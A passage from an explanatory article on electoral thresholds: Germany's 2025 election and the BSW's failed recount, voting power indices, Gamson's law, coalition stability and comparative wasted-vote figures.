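The Union now has a veto, because the parties other than the Union and the AfD have only 270 seats, or 289 with the BSW. In the official result, the minimal winning groups are the Union with the SPD, and the Union with the Greens and the Left. If the BSW enters parliament, there are four such groups, and the Union and the SPD need a third party to win. The BSW's exclusion still helps the Union and the SPD and hurts the Greens and the Left, so that part of the result does not depend on the AfD. The paradox also still holds for the Greens and the Left, since both have fewer seats but more power when the BSW enters.

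The CDU also ruled out coalitions with the Left at a party congress in 2018. If we leave those out too, the Union and the SPD form the only possible majority in the official result, and each has half of the power. If the BSW had entered parliament, every majority would still need the Union and the SPD, plus either the Greens or the BSW. The Union and the SPD would each have 41.7 per cent of the power, while the Greens, with 80 seats, and the BSW, with 34, would each have 8.3 per cent.

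Ruling out more coalitions brings the index closer to the actual negotiations, but makes it depend more on judgements about which coalitions parties will accept. Those judgements can change within one parliamentary term. They also concern coalition governments, whereas a party can vote for a single bill alongside parties with which it would never govern.

### The recount case

The BSW demanded a recount because a few thousand votes had decided whether the government had a majority. The preliminary result put the party 13,435 votes short of the threshold, and corrections before the final result added 4,277 votes to its total. The BSW argued that many more errors remained.

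The Bundestag's *Zweite Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2025), a recommendation by the committee that examines election complaints, sets out the BSW's case. There were 95,109 polling districts, so one more vote for the BSW in every tenth district would have been enough to pass the threshold. The BSW thought that poll workers had often confused it with Bündnis Deutschland, a small party with a similar name that stood next to it on most ballot papers. In one postal district in Warendorf, for example, officials credited ten BSW votes to Bündnis Deutschland and later corrected the mistake. In a Chemnitz district, a recount showed that the first and second votes had probably been swapped, and the correction gave the BSW eight more votes.

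These examples showed that such errors happened, but not that there were enough of them to lift the BSW over the threshold. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Korrekturen zum endgültigen Ergebnis im Bundesgebiet* lists 76,372 votes for Bündnis Deutschland in the final result, after corrections had removed 2,640. To make up its shortfall of 9,529 votes from these alone, the BSW would have needed about one in eight of them to be miscounted BSW votes. It could also have found votes among the 279,141 ballots with invalid second votes. It would have needed about 10,030 of these, slightly more than its shortfall, because each newly valid vote also raises the total from which the 5 per cent is calculated.

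Under the German constitution, the Bundestag decides first on complaints about its own election. On 4 December 2025, the committee recommended rejecting the BSW's complaint. The Union, the SPD, the Greens and the Left voted for the recommendation, and the AfD voted against it. The Bundestag rejected the complaint on 18 December.

The power index would have predicted these votes poorly. By its measure, the Greens and the Left would have gained power from the BSW's entry, but they voted with the governing parties. Every party in the committee would have lost seats if a recount had brought the BSW in, and the members who lost them would have left parliament. The parties may also have found the BSW's evidence unconvincing.

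The BSW then turned to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed the complaint as inadmissible in an order dated 20 October 2026 and published on 18 November. The decision was unanimous, Rath (2026) reports in *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt*, and means there will be no recount. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the BSW had extrapolated from its own checks that about 33,000 votes might have been miscounted. The court held that the complaint did not describe a sufficiently concrete error that could have affected the distribution of seats, and that listing many possible errors was not enough if each remained a conjecture. Wagenknecht had said before the decision that nobody could produce more evidence without access to the ballot papers.

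The court decided that the BSW had not shown enough to justify checking whether the party had really won less than 5 per cent. The official result therefore stands, and the Union and the SPD keep their majority.

The BSW said that it should have 35 members of parliament, one more than in the calculation above, which uses its official vote total. A recount that brought the party over the threshold would have had to find more votes. With about 10,280 extra votes, taken from invalid ballots or from lists without seats, the BSW would also have won a 35th seat at the expense of the AfD. The same groups of parties would have had a majority whether the BSW had 34 seats or 35, so the power indices would be the same.

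### Deleting and adding players in theory

Mathematicians and computer scientists study the exclusion of players as a form of control, which means changing a game's set of players to change someone's power. In the simplest version, the controller deletes some players and leaves the other weights and the quota unchanged. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, give the example of players with 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 votes and a quota of 8. A player with 2 votes has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/4. If a player with 3 votes leaves, the index falls to 3/16. If another player with 2 votes leaves instead, it stays at 1/4.

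A threshold works differently because the remaining parties take over the empty seats. In the German case, we can separate the effect of the BSW's absence from the effect of reallocating its seats by supposing that it had won 34 seats and left them empty, with the quota still at 316. The Shapley-Shubik indices would then be 35.0 per cent for the Union, 26.7 for the AfD, 18.3 for the SPD and 10.0 each for the Greens and the Left. Compared with the house that includes the BSW, the Union and the SPD would gain 1.7 percentage points each, splitting the BSW's 3.3 per cent, and no other party's index would fall.

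Leaving the BSW's seats empty would not change the other parties' absolute Banzhaf indices, which would remain 9/16 for the Union, 7/16 for the AfD, 5/16 for the SPD and 3/16 each for the Greens and the Left. The BSW can decide the outcome only when the Union and the SPD vote together against all the other parties. Its votes can help either side, and the two effects cancel out.

The larger shifts appear only when the quota also falls. With the BSW's seats empty, the other parties have 596 seats, and a simple majority of these is 299. The Union and the SPD have 310, so they can win on their own. The minimal winning groups, and therefore every party's power, are the same as in the official result. Apart from rounding, leaving the seats empty and lowering the quota has the same effect as sharing out the seats and keeping the quota at 316.

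This single new majority makes the Union pivotal when it joins the SPD alone, and the SPD pivotal when it joins the Union alone, which adds 1/20 to the index of each. The AfD, the Greens and the Left each lose 1/30 because they are no longer pivotal when they join the Union and the SPD. The Union's index rises from 35.0 to 40.0 per cent and the SPD's from 18.3 to 23.3, while the AfD's falls from 26.7 to 23.3 and those of the Greens and the Left fall from 10.0 to 6.7 each.

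Kaczmarek and Rothe have also studied versions in which the quota changes in proportion as players join or leave. These are closer to what a threshold does in a parliament, where a majority is more than half of the seats that the remaining parties share.

Adding a member is the reverse of excluding one. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley–Shubik...* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2024) uses the enlargement of the European Union as its main motivation. Poland, for example, might insist that Germany's power must not rise when Ukraine joins. Such a demand makes sense because an old member's power can increase when a new one joins, which is known as the paradox of new members.

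Kaczmarek and Rothe ask whether adding at most k players from a given list to a game can raise a particular player's power. They ask the same question about lowering that player's power, keeping it the same, not lowering it and not raising it. They proved that all five versions are NP^PP-complete for both the Shapley-Shubik and the absolute Banzhaf index. Even checking whether one particular choice of players to add works is a PP problem.

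The proof for raising a player's Banzhaf index starts from a problem about logical formulas, which consist of conditions on true-or-false variables. The problem is whether one can set the first k variables so that most settings of the remaining ones satisfy the formula. Kaczmarek and Rothe translate this into a weighted voting game in which each variable becomes two players, one for "true" and one for "false". The digits of a player's weight record which conditions that setting satisfies. With additional players to fill up the digits, a group reaches a certain target weight only if it contains exactly one of the two players for every variable and the settings they represent satisfy every condition.

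The players for the first k variables are the possible newcomers, and those for the other variables are already in the game, so choosing newcomers corresponds to setting the first k variables. The player whose power we are measuring has one vote and is pivotal only for groups exactly one vote short of the quota. Counting these groups amounts to counting the settings that satisfy the formula, and the construction makes the player's index rise only if most settings satisfy it.

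Deleting players is harder to handle in a proof because all the players are in the game from the start. Kaczmarek and Rothe could not adapt the earlier construction without knowing exactly how many solutions the original logical problem has, so they built a more complicated game. Their 2025 result covers three goals: lowering a player's absolute Banzhaf index, keeping it from rising, and keeping it the same. It does not cover raising the index, or any of the goals for the Shapley-Shubik index.

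## Do small parties have too much power without a threshold?

Defenders of electoral thresholds say they protect the majority from small parties. Without a threshold, a party that few people voted for may decide who governs and demand large concessions for its support. Defenders also argue that a parliament with many parties produces governments that soon collapse.

### The German Liberals' change of partner

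The Venice Commission asks whether it is democratic for a party with about 5 per cent of the votes to decide which large party controls the country by choosing its partner after the election. Its example is the German Liberals (FDP), who in 1982 left Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's Social Democrats (SPD) for Helmut Kohl's Union. The Commission argues that voters now use parliamentary elections mainly to choose a government, so an electoral system that strengthens the two largest parties can be legitimate, although it should not weaken the others excessively.

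Power in 1982 was divided as in the parliament of 49, 49 and 2 seats. The Union had 226 seats, the SPD 218 and the FDP 53, with 249 needed for a majority. Any two parties had a majority together, so each had a third of the power. On 1 October most of the FDP's members voted with the Union to make Kohl chancellor. Kohl accepted that he needed the voters' approval and arranged an early election for March 1983. The FDP fell from 10.6 to 7.0 per cent, but the new coalition won a clear majority.

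This is an awkward example for defenders of thresholds, because Germany already had its 5 per cent rule and the FDP had won twice that. Only a threshold of about 11 per cent would have excluded it. With that threshold and the same votes, the Union would have won an absolute majority of about 253 seats in 1980 with only 44.5 per cent of the vote. The SPD and the FDP together had 53.5 per cent, and the FDP had campaigned to continue their coalition. A threshold high enough to prevent the change of government in 1982 would therefore have put the Union in power two years earlier, against the wishes of most voters.

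A lower threshold can even strengthen a party like the FDP by excluding its competitors. Keeping the Greens out in 1987 would have doubled the FDP's power index from one sixth to one third. The difference would have mattered less in practice, because the Union and the Greens were unlikely to govern together at the time.

The FDP's time in office supports the complaint better than its power index does. If every pair of the three parties had been equally likely to govern, each party would have been in office two thirds of the time. The FDP was in office almost continuously from 1969 to 1998, first with the SPD and then with the Union.

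### How coalition partners divide the ministries

Ministries are the easiest reward to count. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners divide rewards in proportion to what each contributes. In the parliamentary version, which political scientists call Gamson's law, a party's share of the ministries tends to equal its share of the coalition's seats (Cutler et al., 2016, *Cabinet Formation and Portfolio Distribution in European Multi-party Systems*). Eric Browne and Mark Franklin published the first systematic test in 1973, and researchers have since repeatedly found that the two shares are strongly related, with small parties getting slightly more than their proportional share.

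The most recent estimate is in *Refining Gamson* (Martin and Vanberg, 2026), which covers 910 parties in 308 coalition governments in 16 democracies. It first uses the usual method, linear regression, which predicts that a party gets 6.8 per cent of the ministries plus 0.79 times its percentage of the coalition's seats. This explains 89 per cent of the variation. If ministries were exactly proportional to seats, the constant would be 0 and the slope would be 1. Under the regression formula, parties with less than about 32 per cent of the coalition's seats get more than their share of the ministries, and larger ones get less. Paul Warwick and James Druckman obtained almost the same figures in 2006, with a slope of 0.793.

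The formula is flawed because its predicted shares do not add up to 100 per cent. They always add up to 92.6 per cent in a two-party coalition and 113 per cent in a five-party one. Martin and Vanberg therefore compared the logarithm of the ratio between a party's seats and those of its larger partners with the logarithm of the same ratio for ministries, and found a slope of 0.71. With that slope, a party in a two-party coalition that has a third as many seats as its partner can expect 0.46 times as many ministries.

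The table applies both formulas to the smaller party in a two-party coalition.

| Share of the coalition's seats (%) | Ministries, linear formula (%) | Ministries, ratio formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| 20 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| 30 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| 40 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

In a cabinet of 15, a party with a tenth of the coalition's seats could expect 2.6 ministries instead of its proportional 1.5. This small-party bonus is larger than earlier studies suggested, but it amounts to about one ministry. It also varies a lot. Ministries followed seats significantly less closely than the linear formula implies in 148 of the 308 governments, and more closely in only 17.

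The FDP fits this pattern. In Schmidt's 1980 cabinet, it held four of the sixteen ministries, or 25 per cent, and had contributed 20 per cent of the coalition's seats. The ratio formula predicts 4.3 ministries. If the partners had divided the ministries by their power indices, which were equal, the FDP would have had eight.

The bonus gives parties in government a reason to split. Suppose two partners hold 40 and 60 per cent of the coalition's seats, and the smaller can expect 43 per cent of the ministries. If it splits into two equal parties and both stay in the coalition, the ratio formula gives them 48 per cent together. In a cabinet of 15 the increase is less than one ministry, and the formula was estimated from ordinary coalitions, so it may not apply to parties that split for gain. An electoral threshold still removes this option for any party too small to split into two that would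 both pass it.

Counting ministries also leaves out how much each ministry matters and how much influence partners have on policy. The FDP's four included the foreign, interior and economics ministries. According to *Coalition Policy Perception*, a study of voters' expectations, people think that larger and centrist parties have more influence on a coalition's policy, but also that small partners have more than their size would suggest. These perceptions may be wrong, but they help to explain why the complaint about small parties is popular.

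### Seats or voting power?

If parties bargained only with their ability to make or break a majority, a coalition partner's reward would depend on its voting power, not its seats. In *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003) argue that earlier researchers were wrong to measure seats. They replaced each party's seats with the smallest whole numbers that give the same winning coalitions, and studied 240 parliaments without a majority party in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001.

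After this change, the largest bonus went to the party that formed the government, which political scientists call the formateur. Its share of ministries was 15 percentage points higher than its voting weight alone would predict, or about two extra posts in an average cabinet of 15. When Ansolabehere and colleagues used shares of seats instead, the estimated bonus fell to 7 points. Seat shares and voting weights often differ, so the choice of measure affects how much of a formateur's share of ministries appears to come from its size and how much from its role in forming the government.

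Small pivotal parties may choose between two possible prime ministers, but they rarely supply one. In the 36 parliaments where three parties had equal voting weights, the largest party held 44 per cent of the seats on average, the second 39 and the third 12. All three would have the same Shapley-Shubik index, but the largest formed the government in 26 cases and the smallest in only one. The party that formed the government took 63 per cent of the ministries on average, whereas equal bargaining power would suggest half.

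Bargaining theory has trouble explaining why parties' shares of ministries follow their shares of seats so closely. In *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, Gary Cox (2021) suggests that researchers have been wrong to treat each party as a single player. In his model, the negotiations must include everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority, including groups inside the parties. The model predicts that ministries will be divided mostly in proportion to seats, with a bias in favour of small parties. If Cox is right, a power index that treats parties as indivisible blocs overstates what a small pivotal party can demand, because the larger party also has to satisfy its own factions.

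### Which parties enter government

A small party might have too much power because it enters government too often, whatever it receives once there. In *Beyond Seat Share*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Samoilova (2026) tested whether power indices predict entry into government better than seats do. The data cover 626 elections in 37 democracies from 1945 to 2023, excluding those where one party won a majority. In 93 per cent of cases, the party belonged to at least one minimal winning group, so it could in principle have been needed for a majority. The party entered the first government after the election in only 30 per cent of cases.

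Samoilova measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen party that entered government above a randomly chosen party that did not. Random guessing would be right half of the time.

| Model | Correct rankings (%) |
|---|---|
| Seat share alone | 78.9 |
| Seat share and Banzhaf index | 79.7 |
| Seat share and Shapley-Shubik index | 79.4 |
| Seat share and Holler-Packel index | 78.8 |
| Seat share and Deegan-Packel index | 78.7 |

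The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions a party belongs to. Like the Deegan-Packel index, it ignores coalitions with more parties than they need to win. Such coalitions are common in practice, which is probably why neither index helps.

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices improve the prediction only slightly, since both are closely correlated with seat share. A party with more power than its size suggests is therefore somewhat more likely to govern. The models leave more than 80 per cent of the variation unexplained and omit how close the parties are on policy, which matters a great deal in coalition talks. They also treat parties in the same election as independent cases, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

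Most of the parliaments in these studies already had a legal threshold or a fairly high natural one, so the smallest parties are missing from the data. This limits the studies as evidence about thresholds, because a party with 1 per cent of the seats might behave differently from one with 6 per cent.

### Do more parties make governments less stable?

The classic warning is the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the world wars, which had 16 governments in just over a decade and as many as 15 parties in parliament. Carozzi, Cipullo and Repetto (2020), in *Divided They Fall*, also cite the French Fourth Republic, which had 21 governments in 12 years. Across 362 parliamentary terms in 29 European countries between 1944 and 2010, they found that the probability of the government falling early was 2.4 percentage points higher for each additional party in parliament.

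Such comparisons cannot show that the number of parties caused the instability, because a divided society may have both many parties and weak governments. By the end of the Weimar Republic, the greatest obstacle to a majority was the size of the parties that opposed democracy. The Nazis and the Communists won 319 of the 608 seats in July 1932, and each had far more than 5 per cent of the vote. With the same votes, a 5 per cent threshold would have raised the Nazis' share of the seats from 38 to about 41 per cent.

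Carozzi and colleagues found a better test in Spanish towns, where councils elect mayors and can replace them by a vote of no confidence. A party needs 5 per cent of the vote to enter a council. Whether a party finishes just above or just below that threshold is largely luck, so towns where a party barely got in should otherwise be like towns where one barely missed. If mayors lose office more often in the first group, the additional party is the likely cause. The data cover more than 50,000 municipal governments from 1979 to 2014, with over 1,000 successful votes of no confidence.

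*Political fragmentation and government stability* (2022) estimates that an additional party on a council raises the probability that the council unseats the mayor by 5 percentage points. The 2020 working paper version estimated an increase of 4 points, twice the baseline rate. An additional party makes a single-party majority less likely and coalitions easier to break.

Carozzi and colleagues explain the second effect with a bargaining model in which a challenger tries to win over the mayor's partners. When there are more parties, the partners tend to be smaller, and a smaller partner will change sides for a smaller share of the budget. In this account, small parties destabilise governments because they accept less in return for their support, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they demand too much.

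Changing the threshold has a much smaller effect than adding a party, because few councils have a party close to the line. Carozzi and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold from 5 to 6 per cent would reduce the probability of unseating a mayor by 0.75 percentage points, about a quarter of the usual rate. Lowering it to 4 per cent would increase the probability by 0.6 points. Both estimates assume that people would vote the same way.

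Money affected a mayor's chance of being removed about as much as an additional party did. Mayors from the party that governed the region, whose towns tend to receive more funding, were 5 points less likely to lose office through a vote of no confidence. Some of the instability was useful. Less educated mayors were more likely to face such a vote, and their replacements were better educated on average. The unseated mayors' parties were 28 points less likely to win re-election, which suggests that voters often agreed with the council.

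Findings about town councils may not apply to national parliaments, and no comparable experiment exists for national governments. Spain's national parliament first removed a prime minister by a vote of no confidence in 2018, after new parties had broken up the old two-party system. Germany's 5 per cent rule did not prevent the collapse of Chancellor Olaf Scholz's three-party coalition in November 2024.

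The number of parties is also a poor guide to how many of them matter. A worldwide comparison in a collection of opinions by the Venice Commission (2018) found an average of 9.25 parties in parliaments elected by proportional representation, but only 4.74 with more than 3 per cent of the seats. In parliaments elected by majority or plurality, the averages were 5.22 and 3.33. A low threshold could therefore remove about half of the parties under proportional representation while affecting few seats.

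### How courts weigh the defence

Judges have usually accepted that a legislature may use a threshold to prevent fragmentation, but they disagree about how much proof the legislature needs. The European Court of Human Rights considered Turkey's 10 per cent threshold in *Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey*. Mehmet Yumak and Resul Sadak stood in Şırnak in 2002 for DEHAP, a pro-Kurdish party. DEHAP won about 46 per cent of the province's votes but 6.2 per cent nationally, so it received no seats. Two of Şırnak's three seats went to the AKP, which had 14 per cent there, and the third to an independent with less than 10 per cent.

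In July 2008 the court's Grand Chamber ruled by 13 votes to 4 that Turkey had not violated the right to free elections. The judges considered a 10 per cent threshold excessive in general, but accepted that Turkey's aim of avoiding fragmentation was legitimate. The Venice Commission notes that their decision also depended on safeguards, especially the right to stand as an independent, which had allowed some Kurdish politicians to win seats. Turkey kept the 10 per cent threshold until 2022.

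Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been stricter. It starts from the principle that every vote must count equally, so the legislature needs a compelling reason for any threshold and must reconsider it when circumstances change. The court has long accepted the 5 per cent rule for the Bundestag because the Bundestag elects a government that needs its continuing support.

In November 2011 the court struck down the same rule for European elections, by five votes to three. The European Parliament does not have to keep a government in office. It had members from 162 national parties and would have had 169 without the German threshold. The judges did not think seven more parties would prevent the parliament from working, and the rule had left about a tenth of German voters without representation in 2009.

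The Bundestag responded with a 3 per cent threshold, arguing that European politics was becoming more like a contest between a government and an opposition. In February 2014 the court struck this down too, again by five votes to three, because that development was still too uncertain to justify unequal votes. In the election that May, seven parties with between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent of the vote each won one of Germany's 96 seats. EU governments agreed in 2018 to require a threshold of between 2 and 5 per cent in large constituencies, but the rule was not yet in force for the 2024 election.

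The July 2024 ruling on the Bundestag depended on the relationship between the CDU and the CSU. The CSU runs only in Bavaria and won 5.2 per cent of the national vote in 2021. The 2023 law would have excluded it if it fell below 5 per cent, even if it won most Bavarian constituencies. The court still considered a 5 per cent threshold justified in principle, but it saw no need to exclude a party that would form a single parliamentary group with another, as the CSU does with the CDU, if the two together had more than 5 per cent. Excluding such a party would not reduce the number of groups in parliament.

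Weighted voting theory supports this reasoning, since two parties that always vote together have the same influence as one party with all their seats. The difficulty is that a court has to predict whether the parties will stay together.

The Council of Europe's advice on the right level is less consistent. In 2007 its Parliamentary Assembly recommended a maximum of 3 per cent for well-established democracies, and in 2010 it asked member states to consider lowering any threshold above that. The Venice Commission thought 3 per cent a little low and considered 3 to 5 per cent "probably acceptable" in established democracies, with safeguards for national minorities. It was willing to accept up to 10 per cent in new democracies, to encourage simple party systems to develop.

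The Venice Commission's later advice to individual countries was stricter. In a 2012 opinion on Russia, it described thresholds above 5 per cent as problematic. It urged Ukraine to consider going below 5 per cent and repeatedly told Moldova to lower its 6 per cent threshold. Only five lists had won seats in Moldova's previous election, so the Commission asked whether such a high threshold was necessary. These opinions do not bind governments, and none of the levels is based on a calculation of how many parties a parliament can function with.

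### A certain cost and a possible benefit

Opponents of thresholds reply that excluding voters does certain harm for a benefit that is only possible. The German court reasoned similarly about European elections. In the Bundestag election of February 2025, the lists that won no seats received 13.7 per cent of the votes, or about 6.8 million. The Venice Commission's 2010 report had put the usual figure in Germany at 3 to 6 per cent and treated it as small enough to tolerate.

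The threshold does not harm every excluded voter equally. Some lists were so small that they would have won no seats even without a legal threshold. Supporters of others may have been content with a party that got in. But the threshold denied the BSW's 2.5 million voters about 34 seats.

The possible benefit is harder to measure, but the same election is also the best German example of it. With the BSW in parliament, the Union and the SPD would have needed a third partner, and the previous three-party government had just collapsed. A coalition of two is probably easier to keep together, as the Spanish evidence suggests.

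A country can also make its governments more stable without excluding voters. The Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, so parties that oppose the chancellor but cannot agree on a replacement cannot succeed in a vote of no confidence. The Bundestag has removed a chancellor this way only once, when the FDP changed sides in 1982. The rule does not give a government the votes to pass a budget, however, and after Scholz lost his majority, he had to govern without one until the early election.

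## What have thresholds done to votes, seats and majorities?

The legal thresholds in the countries below range from one seat's worth of votes to 7 per cent. For each country, the table shows the percentage of valid votes in a recent election cast for lists that won no seats, calculated from final results and rounded to whole numbers.

| Country | Threshold (%) | Election | Wasted votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
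| Netherlands | 0.67 (one seat) | October 2025 | 1 |
| Greece | 3 | June 2023 | 6 |
| Israel | 3.25 | October 2026 | 5 |
| Armenia | 4 | June 2026 | 17 |
| Austria | 4 | September 2024 | 6 |
| Czech Republic | 5 | October 2025 | 7 |
| Estonia | 5 | March 2023 | 7 |
| Germany | 5 | February 2025 | 14 |
| Moldova | 5 | September 2025 | 6 |
| Poland | 5 | October 2023 | 4 |
| Slovakia | 5 | September 2023 | 17 |
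| Turkey | 7 | May 2023 | 6 |

Some countries set a higher threshold for alliances than for single parties. In Poland, for example, alliances need 8 per cent. Turkey, whose threshold was 10 per cent until 2022, instead counts the votes of allied parties together, so two parties with less than 3 per cent each won seats in 2023.

A country's threshold is a poor guide to its share of wasted votes. Among the six countries with a 5 per cent rule, the share ranges from 4 to 17 per cent. It also changes within countries that keep the same rule. In the Czech Republic it fell from 20 per cent in 2021 to 7 per cent in 2025, and in Slovakia from 28 per cent in 2020 to 17 per cent in 2023. In Germany it rose from about 5 per cent in 2017 to nearly 14 per cent in 2025. Il Foglio's *What does the debate on the electoral threshold tell us about Germany?* (2026) quotes a former judge, Papier, who now considers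 the German rule outdated.

### Measuring the distortion

Wasted votes show how many voters have no representative from the list they chose, and the seat bonus, a party's share of the seats minus its share of the votes, shows who gains from their exclusion. When a threshold excludes a share e of the votes, a party above it with a share v has a bonus of ve/(1 − e), apart from rounding. When 17 per cent of the votes are wasted, a party with 50 per cent gains about 10 percentage points and a party with 10 per cent gains about 2.

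In 1989 the political scientist Michael Gallagher devised an index that combines the gaps for all parties into one number. *An Upper Bound on the District-Level Disproportionality* (2025) calls it by far the most common measure of its kind in political science and gives the formula as

D = √(½ Σ(vᵢ − sᵢ)²),

where vᵢ and sᵢ are party i's shares of the votes and seats. In the 100-seat house from the opening section, where the threshold turned 46, 40, 10 and 4 per cent of the votes into 48, 42, 10 and 0 seats, the gaps are 2, 2, 0 and 4 points. Their squares add up to 24, half of that is 12, and the square root is about 3.5. An index of 0 means that seats match votes exactly.

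Gallagher's index squares the gaps between vote and seat shares, so one party that misses the threshold with 4 per cent adds more to it than four parties with 1 per cent each. Other measures treat this differently, and Gallagher's Trinity College Dublin page, *Least squares index*, notes that they can rank the same results in a different order.

The index also has a ceiling that depends on the number of parties. Researchers usually count parties by their "effective number", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four equal parties have an effective number of 4, while parties with 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent have one of about 1.9. *Disproportionality is Sensitive to the Number of Parties* (2026) proves that when the effective number of parties by votes is N, the index cannot exceed √((N + 1)/(2N)). The worst case is a party with almost no votes winning every seat. The ceiling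 falls from 87 points with two parties to 74 with ten, so the same value means something slightly different in different party systems. Real elections are so far below the ceiling that this matters little for the cases here.

The next table applies these measures to six elections. The indices for Poland and for Israel in 2022 come from Gallagher's *Election indices* (Trinity College Dublin), and the others are calculated with the formula.

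| Election | Side with the most seats | Its votes (%) | Its seats (%) | Wasted votes (%) | Gallagher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey 2002 | AKP | 34.3 | 66.0 | 45.3 | 27.0 |
| Poland 2015 | Law and Justice | 37.6 | 51.1 | 16.6 | 12.6 |
| Israel 2022 | Netanyahu's bloc | 48.4 | 53.3 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Catalonia 2015 | Pro-independence lists | 48.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Israel 2026 | Netanyahu's bloc | 42.1 | 44.2 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
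| Armenia 2026 | Civil Contract | 49.7 | 61.0 | 17.1 | at least 9 |

### Turkey 2002

Only two parties cleared Turkey's 10 per cent threshold in 2002. The AKP, founded a year earlier, won 363 of the 550 seats, and the CHP won 178 with 19.4 per cent of the vote. Nine independents took the rest. Every party that had won seats in 1999 fell short, including the three that had governed together. The DYP came closest, with 9.5 per cent. Parties below the threshold received about 45 per cent of the vote. Some accounts put the wasted vote at 46.3 per cent because they also count the votes for independents.

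The AKP's bonus of 32 points came partly from the threshold and partly from how Turkey allocated seats. Turkey divided its seats among 85 constituencies, averaging six or seven seats each, and used the D'Hondt method in each one. This method works like the German one but drops fractions instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. Each party loses about half a seat on average this way, whatever its size, and the parties share the freed seats in proportion to their votes. In a constituency with M seats and n qualifying parties, a party with a share v of the qualifying parties' votes can therefore expect about v(M + n/2) − ½ seats, so larger parties gain more.

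For the AKP, which had 63.9 per cent of the two qualifying parties' votes, this formula gives 363 seats, the number it won. If the threshold had been 5 per cent and the votes the same, seven parties would have qualified and the AKP would have had 38 per cent of their votes. The formula then gives it about 280 seats, with 276 needed for a majority.

The estimate assumes that each party's votes were spread evenly across the country, but support for the pro-Kurdish DEHAP was concentrated in the south-east. The AKP took seats there that DEHAP would have won, as in Şırnak. The AKP would therefore probably have had fewer than 280 seats, and it is unclear whether it could have governed alone.

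The 10 per cent threshold gave the AKP much more than a bare majority. The Turkish constitution allowed 330 members to pass an amendment subject to a referendum, and 367 to pass one without. The AKP could do the first by itself and was four votes short of the second. With 280 seats or fewer, it would have needed dozens of votes from other parties for either. The CHP, with almost a third of the seats, could not change the result of a vote on an ordinary bill if the AKP's members voted together.

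### Poland 2015

In October 2015 the Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, and became the first party since the end of communism to have a majority there alone. The United Left won 7.55 per cent of the vote, which would have been enough for a single party, but as an alliance it needed 8 per cent and fell about 69,000 votes short. KORWiN, a party on the radical right, won 4.76 per cent and missed the lower threshold for single parties.

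Law and Justice had 45 per cent of the votes of the parties that won seats. An exactly proportional division among those parties would have given it about 207 seats, short of the 231 needed for a majority. The other 28 of its 235 seats came from the D'Hondt method, which Poland applied in 41 constituencies with about eleven seats each. The formula above predicts 233 seats.

Without the threshold, the constituencies would not have given Law and Justice a majority either. If the United Left had qualified with the same votes, Law and Justice would have won about 221 seats under the formula. It would then have needed one partner, and any of the other five parties would probably have been enough, even the Polish People's Party (PSL) with about 12 seats. The other five could have outvoted it only by all voting together. Leaving aside the German minority's single seat, Law and Justice would have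 had a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/3, instead of the 1 it had in the actual parliament, and each of the other five would have had 1/15.

The effective number of parties was 4.45 in votes and 2.75 in seats, according to Trinity College Dublin. If the qualifying parties had received seats in proportion to their votes, leaving the threshold as the only cause of distortion, the Gallagher index would have been 9.4 instead of 12.6.

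### Israel 2022

Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud and its allies won 2,304,964 votes in Israel's November 2022 election. The lists opposed to him won slightly more, 2,331,789, including the votes for Meretz on the left and the Arab party Balad. Meretz missed the 3.25 per cent threshold by about 4,100 votes and Balad by about 16,200. Netanyahu's side won 64 seats and its opponents 56.

Both sides lost votes to the threshold, but Netanyahu's opponents lost more. Meretz and Balad had 289,410 of the 417,400 wasted votes, while the Jewish Home, the largest excluded list on the right, had 56,775. Netanyahu's bloc therefore received a bonus of almost 5 points, and its opponents lost more than 2.

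In the partial results, much depended on the small lists. The Jewish Press (2022) recorded the projected seats at several stages of the count. The right had 69 seats when Ra'am, another Arab party, and Meretz were both below the threshold, and 62 when both were above it. Votes counted between these stages also changed the totals, so the threshold does not explain the whole difference.

If the seats are recalculated from the final votes with a threshold of 2.9 per cent, Meretz wins four seats and Balad three, and Netanyahu's bloc still has a majority with 61. Under the actual threshold, Meretz and Balad could both have entered with about 21,700 additional votes between them. Balad would then have had four seats, and the two sides would have tied at 60. The threshold widened a narrow majority, which the bloc would have lost only if both parties had won enough new votes, or if the threshold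 had been lower and Balad had won a few more votes.

The difference between 64 and 61 seats affected power inside the bloc. Netanyahu needed all four of his lists in either case, since the smallest, United Torah Judaism, had seven seats. But the Religious Zionism list split into three parties soon after the election, and one of them, Noam, had a single member. The coalition could pass a bill without Noam when it had 64 seats, but with 61, that one member could have denied it a majority. In a 60–60 tie, Netanyahu would have had to win over a member from the other side.

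### Catalonia 2015

Catalonia's regional election of September 2015 became a vote on independence. Two lists campaigned for it, Junts pel Sí and the smaller, far-left CUP. Together they won a majority, 72 of the 135 seats, with 48.05 per cent of the votes cast for lists. The other main parties, which opposed independence or had not committed themselves to it, won 50.82 per cent of the votes but only 63 seats.

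The threshold played only a small part in this. The main cause was that the less populous provinces, where support for independence was stronger, have more seats per voter than Barcelona. The 3 per cent threshold applies separately in each of the four constituencies, and it kept out the Christian democratic party Unió, which had 2.5 per cent of the vote overall. Even without Unió, the parties opposing the two pro-independence lists in parliament had slightly more votes than those lists. Without a threshold, Unió would probably have won about two seats in Barcelona. If both had come from the pro-independence lists, those lists would still have had 70 seats, two more than they needed for a majority.

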